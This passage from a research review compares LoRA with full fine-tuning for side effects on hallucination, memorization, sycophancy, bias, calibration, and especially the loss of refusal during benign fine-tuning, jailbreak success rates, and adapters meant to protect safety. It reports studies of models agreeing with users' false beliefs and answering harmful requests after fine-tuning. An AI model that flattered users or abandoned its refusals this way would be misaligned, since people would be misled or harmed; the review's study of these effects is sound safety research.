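Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured factual accuracy more directly in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They trained models on 8,000 questions that each model could already answer and 8,000 that it couldn't, then tested them on other known facts that weren't in the training data.

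Qwen2.5-1.5B first learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. The table shows that the fall depended on which matrices the team trained and on whether the data contained new facts.

| What training changed | New facts learned | Held-out facts still correct |
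|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward matrices only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All weights, no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

None of the runs in the table used LoRA. When the team tried LoRA at several ranks, accuracy on held-out facts stayed between 78% and 84%, so low rank gave little protection. A learning rate that was too low could only have made LoRA look more protective on this test.

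A penalty for moving away from the model's earlier output probabilities worked much better. It kept accuracy on held-out facts at 91%, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. This fits the idea that forgetting depends more on how much a model's behavior changes than on the rank of the update.

Where people put LoRA adapters may partly explain the 2024 results and the method's reputation for changing only style. Many LoRA users at that time adapted only the attention matrices. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only those matrices, the model learned the format but almost none of the facts, even with no limit on rank.

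Ordinary instruction tuning showed a similar trade-off. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from the widely used Alpaca instruction dataset. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak when training changed every weight, and 0.9 points below when it changed only the attention weights. However, the attention-only model improved less at following instructions. Its preference score on AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of answers, rose from 38.8% to 47.2%, compared with a rise to 50.5% when training changed every weight.

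The forgetting seems to come from interference between similar facts. When a model learned invented facts about things with realistic names, such as a fictional city called Bergadena, it began to make mistakes about real cities. When the invented things had random codes for names, it forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. Similarly, Ghosh and colleagues found that wrong details tend to come from training examples about similar ideas. A developer could reduce the risk under either method by leaving unfamiliar facts out of data meant only to teach a style.

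### Copying from the training data

Full fine-tuning may also make a model more likely to repeat whole passages. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers and ran plagiarism-detection software on 1,000 samples from each model. When every training text was repeated 20 times, the software flagged paraphrased training text in more than half of the samples from the smallest fully fine-tuned model. It found almost no copying after LoRA at any model size or level of repetition.

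Wang and Li give a single learning rate for these runs, 2×10⁻⁴, which is common for LoRA but high for full fine-tuning, so the same doubt applies. They also report that LoRA performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning on the task, but some of their measures barely change with training. In a test with medical conversations, one score for overlap with reference answers was 0.208 before fine-tuning, 0.213 after LoRA and 0.214 after full fine-tuning. These changes are too small to show that the two models learned the same amount.

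*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) presents LoRA as a way to reduce memorization in federated learning, where several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. The paper checks that LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning reach similar accuracy on medical questions before comparing what they memorize. It also notes that different models may reach their best accuracy after different numbers of training rounds.

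*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning at about the same training loss and found little difference in privacy. It measured privacy with membership inference, an attack that tries to guess whether a particular example was in the training data. LoRA was slightly more resistant than full fine-tuning in one image model and marginally less resistant, on average, in Llama-2-7B. These models were classifiers, and detecting that a text was in the training data is different from getting a model to reproduce it. Even so, the result suggests that part of LoRA's advantage in Wang and Li's experiments may come from weaker training.

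### Training a model to be warm

A model may give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one or because it goes along with a mistaken user, which is called sycophancy. No published experiment seems to compare honesty or sycophancy in the same model after LoRA and after full fine-tuning, matched for how much the model learned. The nearest evidence is a study of friendliness that used LoRA on some models and, apparently, full fine-tuning on another.

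In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations, instructing it to make them warmer without changing the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They used rank-8 LoRA for four open models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI's fine-tuning interface for GPT-4o. They state that this interface performs full-parameter fine-tuning, although its implementation is proprietary.

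All five warm models made more mistakes than the originals. On ordinary questions, the average error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Warm models were also more sycophantic. When a user stated a wrong belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

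Standard tests would mostly have missed the problem. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, except that the smallest model's general knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

Two further experiments suggest that the warmth itself caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues first trained three of the models, including GPT-4o, on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the consistent losses seen in the warm models. They then instructed the same three original models to be warm, without changing their weights. This also tended to reduce accuracy, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than those from warm fine-tuning.

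The instruction experiment is relevant because if a model becomes less accurate when it is only asked to be warm, the connection between warmth and error must already exist in the model. Either update method could then strengthen that connection, which would explain why the LoRA models and GPT-4o changed in the same direction.

This is still not a matched comparison, because no model was trained with both methods and only one model represents full fine-tuning. GPT-4o also differs from the others in size and earlier training, and it made fewer errors before fine-tuning. Any of these differences could make the increase in errors larger or smaller.

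The study team adjusted GPT-4o's learning rate until its warmth rose in about the same way as the open models' did, which roughly matched the learned behavior. This makes for a fairer comparison than matching the learning rates would. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), instead describes the same setting as an attempt to approximate the open models' learning rate.

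A proper test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train a smaller open model with low-rank and full-parameter fine-tuning until both versions gave equally warm answers, then compare how often each version agreed with a mistaken user.

### What small updates can do to honesty

Two LoRA-only studies show what low-rank training can do in this area, though they can't show whether full fine-tuning would do the same.

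Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, trained rank-16 adapters on 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers to trivia questions to make two models less sycophantic. The rate of agreement with a user's false belief fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A small adapter can therefore greatly reduce sycophancy, at least on trivia.

The LoRA training seems to have changed how the models used an internal signal without removing it. Pandey found that largely the same attention heads respond to a false statement and to a user's false belief. In a separate test on Gemma-2-2B, switching off these shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed. After the LoRA training, a detector built on the sycophancy signal recognized false statements about as well as before.

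Pandey saw a similar pattern between two releases of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, while most of the shared heads remained the same. The two releases don't compare update methods, but they give some reason to think that this kind of persistence is not specific to small adapters, where low rank limits what training can change.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two LoRA versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible false ones. A simple classifier could distinguish the two versions almost perfectly by their activations. This result could be interpreted as the classifier detecting a sign of dishonesty.

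A control experiment showed why that conclusion would be premature. Zolfaghari trained two more LoRA versions of each model on random datasets unrelated to honesty, and a classifier could also tell those apart almost perfectly. The directions that separated the two pairs were mostly different, so the first classifier wasn't just detecting LoRA training in general. But when the questions were reworded, its score fell from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

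Zolfaghari warns that the false-answer models may simply have learned to produce wrong answers, rather than "knowing" the right ones and hiding them. The experiment shows that a short LoRA run can leave a clear internal trace, but not that the trace represents dishonesty or that full fine-tuning would leave a weaker or stronger one.

### Social bias

Two papers from May 2024 reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether LoRA makes models more biased. In *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) took models that completed sentences about gender and sexuality with insults or stereotypes, and trained them on harmless completions to remove the bias. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful completions. LoRA adapters with low ranks left most of them, and adapters with higher ranks removed more.

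Ding and colleagues found no consistent pattern of LoRA making models less fair than full fine-tuning. They compared the two methods on detecting hate speech, classifying faces, translating and guessing the gender of a reviewer. In the hate-speech task, for instance, they checked whether accuracy differed with the religion or race of the people a post was about, and whether the model flagged posts about some groups more often than others. LoRA looked less fair on one image model, but the difference disappeared with a stronger one. LoRA's rank had little effect on fairness.

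Das and colleagues trained models to be less biased, so a model that learned less from the data remained more biased. Ding and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that don't teach fairness and compared models that performed similarly on them, so their results are better evidence about side effects. The results from Das and colleagues show that low-rank training can be too weak to change an unwanted trait, whether because of the rank or the other training settings.

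The same model, Tulu, wrote the harmless completions for training and judged whether the final outputs were harmful. This may have biased the measurements in favor of the fully fine-tuned models if they imitated Tulu's writing more closely.

Staying close to the original model can thus protect facts the model already had right, but it can also preserve stereotypes the developer wanted to remove.

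When the training data was biased, models learned the bias with both methods. Ding and colleagues trained models to translate from Turkish, which has gender-neutral pronouns, using English translations that followed stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. Mistral-7B learned about the same amount of bias with both methods, but Llama-2-7B learned less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

One study tried to measure bias by asking models yes-or-no questions about the reviewer's gender for 50,000 reviews. The fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B chose "Yes" more than 99% of the time, while the LoRA version chose "No" 99% of the time. Reversing the meaning of "Yes" and "No" left the models' choices unchanged, so the gap reflected a preference for one word rather than a difference in gender bias. Yes-or-no questions about honesty could mislead researchers comparing the two methods in the same way.

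### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Ding and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups a model's answers into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and gets 85 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the error is 0.05.

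LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar calibration errors, both overall and for the worst-calibrated groups. LoRA's predicted probabilities clustered more near 0 and 1, which Ding and colleagues interpret as a sign of overconfidence. But a model is overconfident only if it is wrong more often than its predicted probabilities imply, and the similar calibration errors suggest that any extra overconfidence from LoRA was small.

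These measurements came from classifiers that assign a probability to each label. A chatbot can also express confidence in words, and fine-tuning for a warm or authoritative tone could change those words without making the answers more accurate. Comparing how often LoRA and fully fine-tuned chatbots are right when they sound certain would be a more direct test of honesty.

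## Losing refusal during ordinary fine-tuning

Researchers have compared LoRA and full fine-tuning more often on refusal than on honesty. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behavior even when the new data contains nothing harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank. After LoRA training on 1,600 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset, it began its reply with advice on planning the robbery. When it was instead given the same amount of training on grade-school math problems, it still refused.

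### What changes inside the model

A model might refuse less because it no longer recognizes harmful requests, or because it recognizes them and answers anyway. To tell these apart, Cao and colleagues built on earlier work on the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations. It is the difference between two averages:

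r = (average h for harmful requests) − (average h for harmless requests).

Here h is the list of activations at a token just before the model's answer, usually the last token of the chat template. The template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The further h lies along r, the more the model tends to refuse.

Cao and colleagues examined this position and an earlier one, the last token of the request itself. They trained a probe at each position in each original model, a simple classifier that uses activations to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. For each version, they measured the gap between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests as a share of the gap in the original model.

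At the end of the request, every fine-tuned model kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the median separation was only 38% of the original in the 84 models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points, and 87% in the others. The refusal direction showed nearly the same pattern (43% and 88%). The models that refused less still represented harmful requests differently from harmless ones, but they began their answers in a state closer to the one that harmless requests produce.

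A probe can detect information in the activations that the model doesn't use, so these results don't prove that the change before the answer causes the loss of refusal. The probes also worked less well on requests from other sources. On those requests, the models that refused less kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request, so recognition may also weaken slightly.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They gave a Llama model extra training in refusal and then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 59.6% of harmful requests. When they made every reply begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", the rate fell to 2.1%. The model can't learn anything about safety from the phrase, so it must have kept most of what it needed to refuse.

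Copying the original model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model at the start of the answer restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had over compliant ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model computes its next token directly from those activations, so copying them would undo almost any change in earlier layers.

The reason harmless data has this effect is still unclear. One plausible explanation is that instruction datasets show an assistant answering every request, so the model learns to start answering at once. This would explain why the math problems did less damage in Cao and colleagues' example.

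### How much refusal LoRA removes

How much refusal a model loses depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on harmless datasets for question answering, mathematics, news classification and general instructions. On three sets of harmful prompts, average rates of harmful answers rose from 1–5% to 19–31%. On one of these sets, Llama's rate was 0.8% after training on news classification and 85.6% after training on a general instruction dataset with the same LoRA settings.

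Cao and colleagues found that instruction data increased harmful compliance most often. They trained LoRA versions of seven models on five datasets, with three seeds each. Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points in all 21 runs on Alpaca, 18 on Dolly (another instruction dataset), and 15 on a set of coding instructions. Medical exam questions never caused a rise that large, and math problems did so in only one of the seven models. This pattern isn't reliable, however, since Aliev and colleagues found that training on multiple-choice questions about everyday physical tasks raised Qwen's rate of harmful answers from 0.6% to 67.7% on the same set of prompts.

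Harmful compliance after fine-tuning also depends on chance. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, three runs with the same model and data typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Three of these teams tested both methods on the same models and data. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered. The figures from Cao and colleagues are averages over three instruction datasets with three seeds each, and those from Guo and colleagues are averages over two seeds.

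| Source | Model and data | Before | LoRA | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 1,600 examples | 0.7 | 43.7 | 75.6 |
| | Qwen3-8B, 1,600 examples | 3.1 | 27.4 | 52.0 |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 examples | 6.2 | 2.4 | 75.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, 5,000 examples | 6.2 | 44.8 | 71.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, 100 examples | 7.3 | 4.5 | 63.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, 5,000 examples | 7.3 | 9.1 | 57.9 |
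| Aliev and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, four question-answering tasks | 4.0 | 21.8 | 14.6 |

The largest gaps come from Guo and colleagues, but their learning rates favored LoRA. They used 5×10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and 2×10⁻⁴ for LoRA, a ratio of four. Each run on 100 examples lasted about 20 steps, and Thinking Machines Lab tentatively recommends a ratio of about 15 for runs that short, so the LoRA models had probably learned very little.

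Full fine-tuning seriously damaged Llama's general knowledge as well as its refusals. Its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The LoRA model still scored 65.3% after 5,000 examples, but it answered 44.8% of harmful requests, so LoRA's early protection did not last in Llama.

Cao and colleagues' comparison is fairer because it used the usual ten-to-one ratio of learning rates and the same number of steps. Full fine-tuning still weakened refusal much more than LoRA did. In Qwen3-8B, even the safest fully fine-tuned model complied more often than the worst LoRA model. But they did not search for each method's best learning rate, and their adapters covered only the attention matrices, which tends to make LoRA learn less. The LoRA models may have refused more because they had learned less from the data.

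The activations fit that explanation. In Llama, full fine-tuning left 23–26% of the original separation just before the answer, compared with 27–34% for LoRA on the same datasets. In Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning left 32–41% and LoRA left 44–53%. Full fine-tuning seems to have produced a larger version of the same change, and longer or stronger LoRA training might have done so too.

Only Aliev and colleagues compared models that had learned their tasks equally well, with average accuracy on the four tasks of 85.8% after LoRA and 85.7% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning produced fewer harmful answers on every task, the reverse of the earlier comparisons. This is the closest to a matched comparison of refusal loss, but it is too weak to settle the question because the paper doesn't give the settings for full fine-tuning and its LoRA results are inconsistent. The LoRA model trained on science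 questions gave harmful answers 8.6% of the time in this comparison but 41.7% of the time in the paper's main results, a far larger difference than the one between the two methods.

At common settings, full fine-tuning on instruction data tends to weaken refusal more than LoRA does. We don't know whether this would still be true if both methods had learned the same amount.

### Similar losses on harmful prompts

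*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang et al., *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, April 2026) argues that LoRA and full fine-tuning both leave a model's underlying safety behavior largely intact. For three models, the correlations between the original and fine-tuned versions' "responses" to harmful content were between 0.992 and 0.995 after LoRA and between 0.852 and 0.990 after full fine-tuning. On harmless datasets, the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.

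The correlations, however, compare the models' losses on given texts, not what the models wrote. The higher the loss, the lower the probability the model assigns to the text. A high correlation means that texts with higher losses under one model also tend to have higher losses under the other, but it doesn't detect a shift that affects all the texts equally. If three harmful texts have losses of 8, 9 and 10 before fine-tuning and 2, 3 and 4 afterward, the correlation is 1, even though all three have become much more probable. In one Llama model, the average loss on harmful content did stay high, falling only from 8.54 to 8.09.

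These results are compatible with a large loss of refusal. They agree with the evidence from probes that fine-tuning leaves intact much of a model's handling of harmful content, but they can't show which method preserves refusal better.

### Adapters and trained prompts

LoRA is one of several methods that leave the original weights frozen. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compared four of these methods on models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. LoRA and IA³ are adapter-based, and IA³ learns numbers that scale some of the model's internal signals up or down. Prompt tuning and P-tuning train artificial token embeddings that the model reads along with the user's message. The comparison did not include full fine-tuning.

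The study fine-tuned 235 models on harmless conversations and another 96 on coding data, then tested them on 11 categories of unsafe requests. Adapter-based methods were generally safer than prompt-based ones, which more often made models less safe. The results also depended heavily on the base model. Llama was fairly stable and Qwen became slightly safer, but Gemma's safety fell sharply and Mistral's results varied most.

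Prompt tuning had poor safety results, even though it changes none of the model's weights and usually trains far fewer parameters than LoRA. This is a reason to doubt that LoRA protects refusal simply by training fewer parameters, because prompt tuning should then have been the safest method.

### Why a safe start may not last

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training on an unrelated task can disturb refusal even if refusal depends on only a few directions among a model's billions of weights. A random update would almost never point along those directions, but they argue that training can start out harmless and still drift into them as it continues.

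A toy model with two weights, x and y, shows how. Both start at zero. Safety depends only on y, and moving it causes damage of ½λy², where λ measures how sensitive safety is. The loss on the new task is

L = −x − kxy,

where k is a positive constant. At the start, changing y has no effect on this loss, so training moves only x. But once x is above zero, raising y lowers the loss too, so training begins to move y as well. After a short training time t,

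x ≈ t,  y ≈ kt²/2,  damage ≈ λk²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. A developer who checked only the first step would see no danger at all.

Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for larger models under three conditions. Safety must depend on a small set of sensitive directions, the first updates must be nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the new task's loss must bend training toward them. In the toy model, the term kxy supplies the curvature. The damage early in training then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time.

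In the toy model, a developer could prevent the damage by blocking every change to y. This may fail in a real model because the sensitive directions can rotate as the weights change. A method that measures them only before training may therefore protect the wrong ones. LoRA has no built-in protection, since training can still move the weights along the sensitive directions.

The paper's conclusion that the loss of safety is inevitable holds only if its conditions are met. The experiments confirmed that safety depends on relatively few directions. They did not measure whether the curvature of real tasks bends training toward those directions, a calculation the team considers too computationally demanding.

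The experiments did test the simpler prediction that a finished update does more harm the more it overlaps with the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning of two small models, the overlap mostly distinguished datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm. After LoRA, the overlap was not clearly related to harm. Springer and colleagues suspect this is because intruder dimensions change which directions matter most in the fine-tuned model. If so, a safety check developed on fully fine-tuned models may not work on LoRA models.

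### Disputes over measurement

All of these comparisons assume that researchers can reliably measure a loss of refusal. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) give strong reasons to doubt this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on five harmless datasets, saved each model after each of five epochs (passes through the data), and tested each saved version on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmarks.

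Their conclusions depended on several choices that papers often make arbitrarily:

- **Epoch.** Safety generally got worse during the first one or two epochs and then improved. By the fifth, the two models with 8 billion parameters gave about as many harmful answers as before fine-tuning. A researcher who stopped after one epoch would report more damage.
- **Model.** The smallest Llama model became less safe on average, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which began with a high rate of harmful answers (27%), often became safer.
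- **Benchmark.** After training on math problems, the larger Llama model looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.
- **Judge.** One judge model counted harmful answers and another counted any answer that complied with the request. For the smallest Llama model trained on Alpaca, the first rate fell between the first and fifth epochs while the second rose.

Some of the measured harm came from mislabelled replies. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter sometimes answered unsafe prompts the same way, and the judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. This is largely why the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a harmful-answer rate of 48.7% after training on science questions.

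This problem could also affect the comparison by Aliev and colleagues, in which all four tasks had yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. If one update method made the model more likely to answer in single letters, that could have appeared in the judge's scores as a difference in safety. They used a different judge, though, which may have handled such replies better or worse. Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed on 98.7% of answers from most of the LoRA models but only 93.3% of answers from the fully fine-tuned ones, which were less fluent.

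Different teams can get different results even with the same model and dataset. Cao and colleagues found that after LoRA training on a collection of math problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.3% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than before. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also trained the model on these problems with LoRA, and saw harmful answers rise from 5.1% to 6.9% in the version with the best math score. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to protect refusal during fine-tuning, reports a substantial loss of safety.

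Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing the training settings that give the best accuracy on the new task, as a developer would, and only then measuring safety. They also recommend checking whether the answers to unsafe prompts are coherent. They tested only LoRA, but the same procedure would improve comparisons with full fine-tuning.

### Changing the training objective

The choice of training objective may matter as much as the choice of update method. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives using the same LoRA setup. They measured how often jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, succeeded. Besides ordinary supervised fine-tuning, they tested these objectives:

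- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favor a better answer over a worse one.
- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines this kind of comparison with supervised fine-tuning.
- Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behavior to some training prompts, so that the model links the behavior to being asked for it.
- Conditional fine-tuning puts a control tag, such as "safe" or "unsafe", before each prompt.
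- KL-regularized fine-tuning penalizes KL divergence from the original model.

The training objectives gave similar results with up to 50,000 tokens of training data. They diverged at 200,000 tokens or more, with jailbreak success rising fastest under supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After training on 800,000 tokens of math problems with ORPO, a Llama model solved 60.0% of test problems, and jailbreaks against it succeeded 8.7% of the time. With inoculation prompting, the jailbreak success rate was slightly higher, at 9.3%, but the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

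The objectives differ less when results are averaged over all amounts of training. On math problems, jailbreaks succeeded 6.8% of the time after ORPO, 8.5% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning (the second-lowest rate of the six objectives) and 11.5% after KL regularization. On each of the other three datasets, all six objectives were within 1.6 points of one another, about the size of the uncertainty in each figure. Any benefit from the choice of objective therefore seems limited to longer training and may depend on the task.

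ORPO also had an advantage because the rejected answers in its data included unsafe ones. DPO had the same advantage but did much worse in long training, so the unsafe examples can't be the whole explanation. All the experiments used LoRA, and nobody seems to have tested whether the objectives rank the same way under full fine-tuning.

### Adapters that protect refusal

Several variants of LoRA try to keep an update from disturbing whatever makes a model safe. Safe LoRA (2024) is applied after training. It subtracts the weights of a model without safety training from those of its aligned version, and uses the difference to define a subspace that it treats as related to safety. If an adapter's update departs too far from this subspace, Safe LoRA projects the update onto it. SaLoRA (2025) instead adds a fixed module that keeps the new features perpendicular to those the original model used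 for safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Safe LoRA with plain LoRA. For Safe LoRA, they selected both the most accurate version and the one with the fewest harmful answers. Each cell in the table gives task accuracy, then the rate of harmful answers, in percent.

| Model and task | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion, mathematics | 68.5; 6.9 | 67.8; 3.2 | 49.7; 2.5 |
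| Llama, 8 billion, science | 74.1; 3.6 | 69.9; 6.7 | 67.7; 3.3 |
| Qwen, 4 billion, mathematics | 72.8; 8.5 | 79.1; 6.9 | 78.1; 6.6 |
| Qwen, 8 billion, science | 77.7; 5.7 | 75.9; 9.7 | 67.8; 6.6 |

On mathematics, the most accurate version of Safe LoRA halved Llama's rate of harmful answers with almost no loss of accuracy. Safe LoRA improved both accuracy and safety for the smaller Qwen model. But it made the larger Qwen model less accurate and less safe on science questions. A developer would have to test Safe LoRA on the particular model and task before relying on it.

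*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after training on harmless data, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate rose from 82% to 99% with SaLoRA and to 95% with plain LoRA, so most of the increase did not come from SaLoRA's protection. A higher refusal rate is only an improvement if the model still answers harmless requests. SaLoRA gave limited protection against deliberate attempts to remove a model's safeguards. Such attempts can succeed under both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

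Aliev and colleagues' method, HyperSafe, adds a small network to the fine-tuned model without changing the model's weights. The network reads the model's activations and triggers a refusal when a prompt is harmful. This cut harmful answers to below 1% on average. A network generated for a LoRA model, used unchanged on a fully fine-tuned model trained for the same task, cut that model's rate of harmful answers from 14.6% to 0.1%. Both update methods must therefore leave harmful requests recognizable in similar ways, at least on the four tasks tested.

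Developers can also repair refusal after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that training on 10 safety examples reduced harmful answers to 0% in models that had lost their refusals after 100 harmless examples. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. General test scores mostly changed little, but one fully fine-tuned model lost 10.6 points on a reading test, while the LoRA model with the same earlier safety training lost almost nothing.

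## Teaching a model to refuse

Developers also fine-tune models to refuse more often. The side effects of this training matter most for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Learning to reason tends to make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, so developers often add a round of safety training afterward. This can lower the model's scores in mathematics, science and programming. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave this drop its name. LoRA seems to reduce the safety tax, but the main comparisons don't separate the effect of low rank from that of gentler training.

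### The safety tax

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax formally. If J is a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, then

safety tax = max(0, J before safety training − J after it).

Huang and colleagues measured it in s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from an ordinary Qwen chat model. They trained all its weights on 1,000 harmful requests from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every answer consists of the thought "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal. SafeChain's answers contain long chains of thought. Reasoning accuracy in the table is an average over AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions).

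| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model ended up worse at reasoning than before it had learned to reason.

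### Refusal training with LoRA

In *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) repeated this kind of training with both low-rank and full-parameter updates. They used DirectRefusal to train three models: two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, all of which DeepSeek had trained to imitate its large reasoning model R1. They tested safety on BeaverTails and on StrongREJECT, a set of about 310 harmful requests. They tested reasoning on AIME, GPQA and the programming benchmarks HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

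Full fine-tuning made the models safe but reduced their reasoning accuracy, while LoRA made them about as safe and preserved most of their reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the best LoRA checkpoints scored higher than the original model on every reasoning benchmark, but their share of safe answers was about 3 percentage points lower than after full fine-tuning. In the 14-billion-parameter model, LoRA was about as safe as full fine-tuning and slightly worse at reasoning than the original. The comparison with the original slightly favors LoRA, because the best of ten checkpoints can score well partly by chance.

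Xue and Mirzasoleiman base their explanation on evidence that refusal depends on only one or a few directions in a model. Full fine-tuning changed far more directions. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the stable rank of its updates, which measures how many directions carry most of the change, was about 40 to 100 in most layers. They suspect that many of these changes were unnecessary for refusal and interfered with reasoning.

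Rank-1 adapters were enough to teach refusal. In the 14-billion-parameter model, reasoning got worse as the rank increased, though only slightly between ranks 1 and 8, and safety fell between ranks 4 and 64. Because α stayed at 16, the multiplier α/r fell from 16 at rank 1 to 0.25 at rank 64. This weaker scaling could explain why the high-rank adapters learned less about refusal, but it is harder to see how it could have damaged reasoning. The decline in reasoning is therefore better evidence against high rank.

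The location of the adapter also mattered. Adding adapters to the attention matrices brought no clear benefit once the feed-forward matrices had them. Each feed-forward block in these models has two matrices that expand its input into a longer list of numbers (the gate and up projections) and one that shortens it again (the down projection). Adapting only the up projection usually worked as well as adapting all three, and better on the programming benchmarks. Adapting only the gate or down projection worked less well. Adapting only the middle layers (17 to 32) balanced safety and reasoning better than adapting only the early or late ones, and nearly matched adapting every layer.

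### A theory of excess rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also studied a simplified model in which both reasoning and refusal are linear regression tasks. The whole network is one matrix W, and each task has a target matrix Θ. The inputs for a task carry a strong signal, of strength s, in that task's own subspace and weak noise, of strength σ, everywhere else. The loss is

L(W) = s²‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ²‖(I − P)W‖²,

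where P keeps only the part of a matrix that lies in the task's subspace, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term penalizes wrong responses to the signal, and the second penalizes any response to the noise.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The base task (reasoning) and the safety task (refusal) use perpendicular subspaces. The model starts with W = Θ_base, so it reasons perfectly and can't refuse. The tasks are scaled so that a model that ignores either signal has a loss of C on that task.
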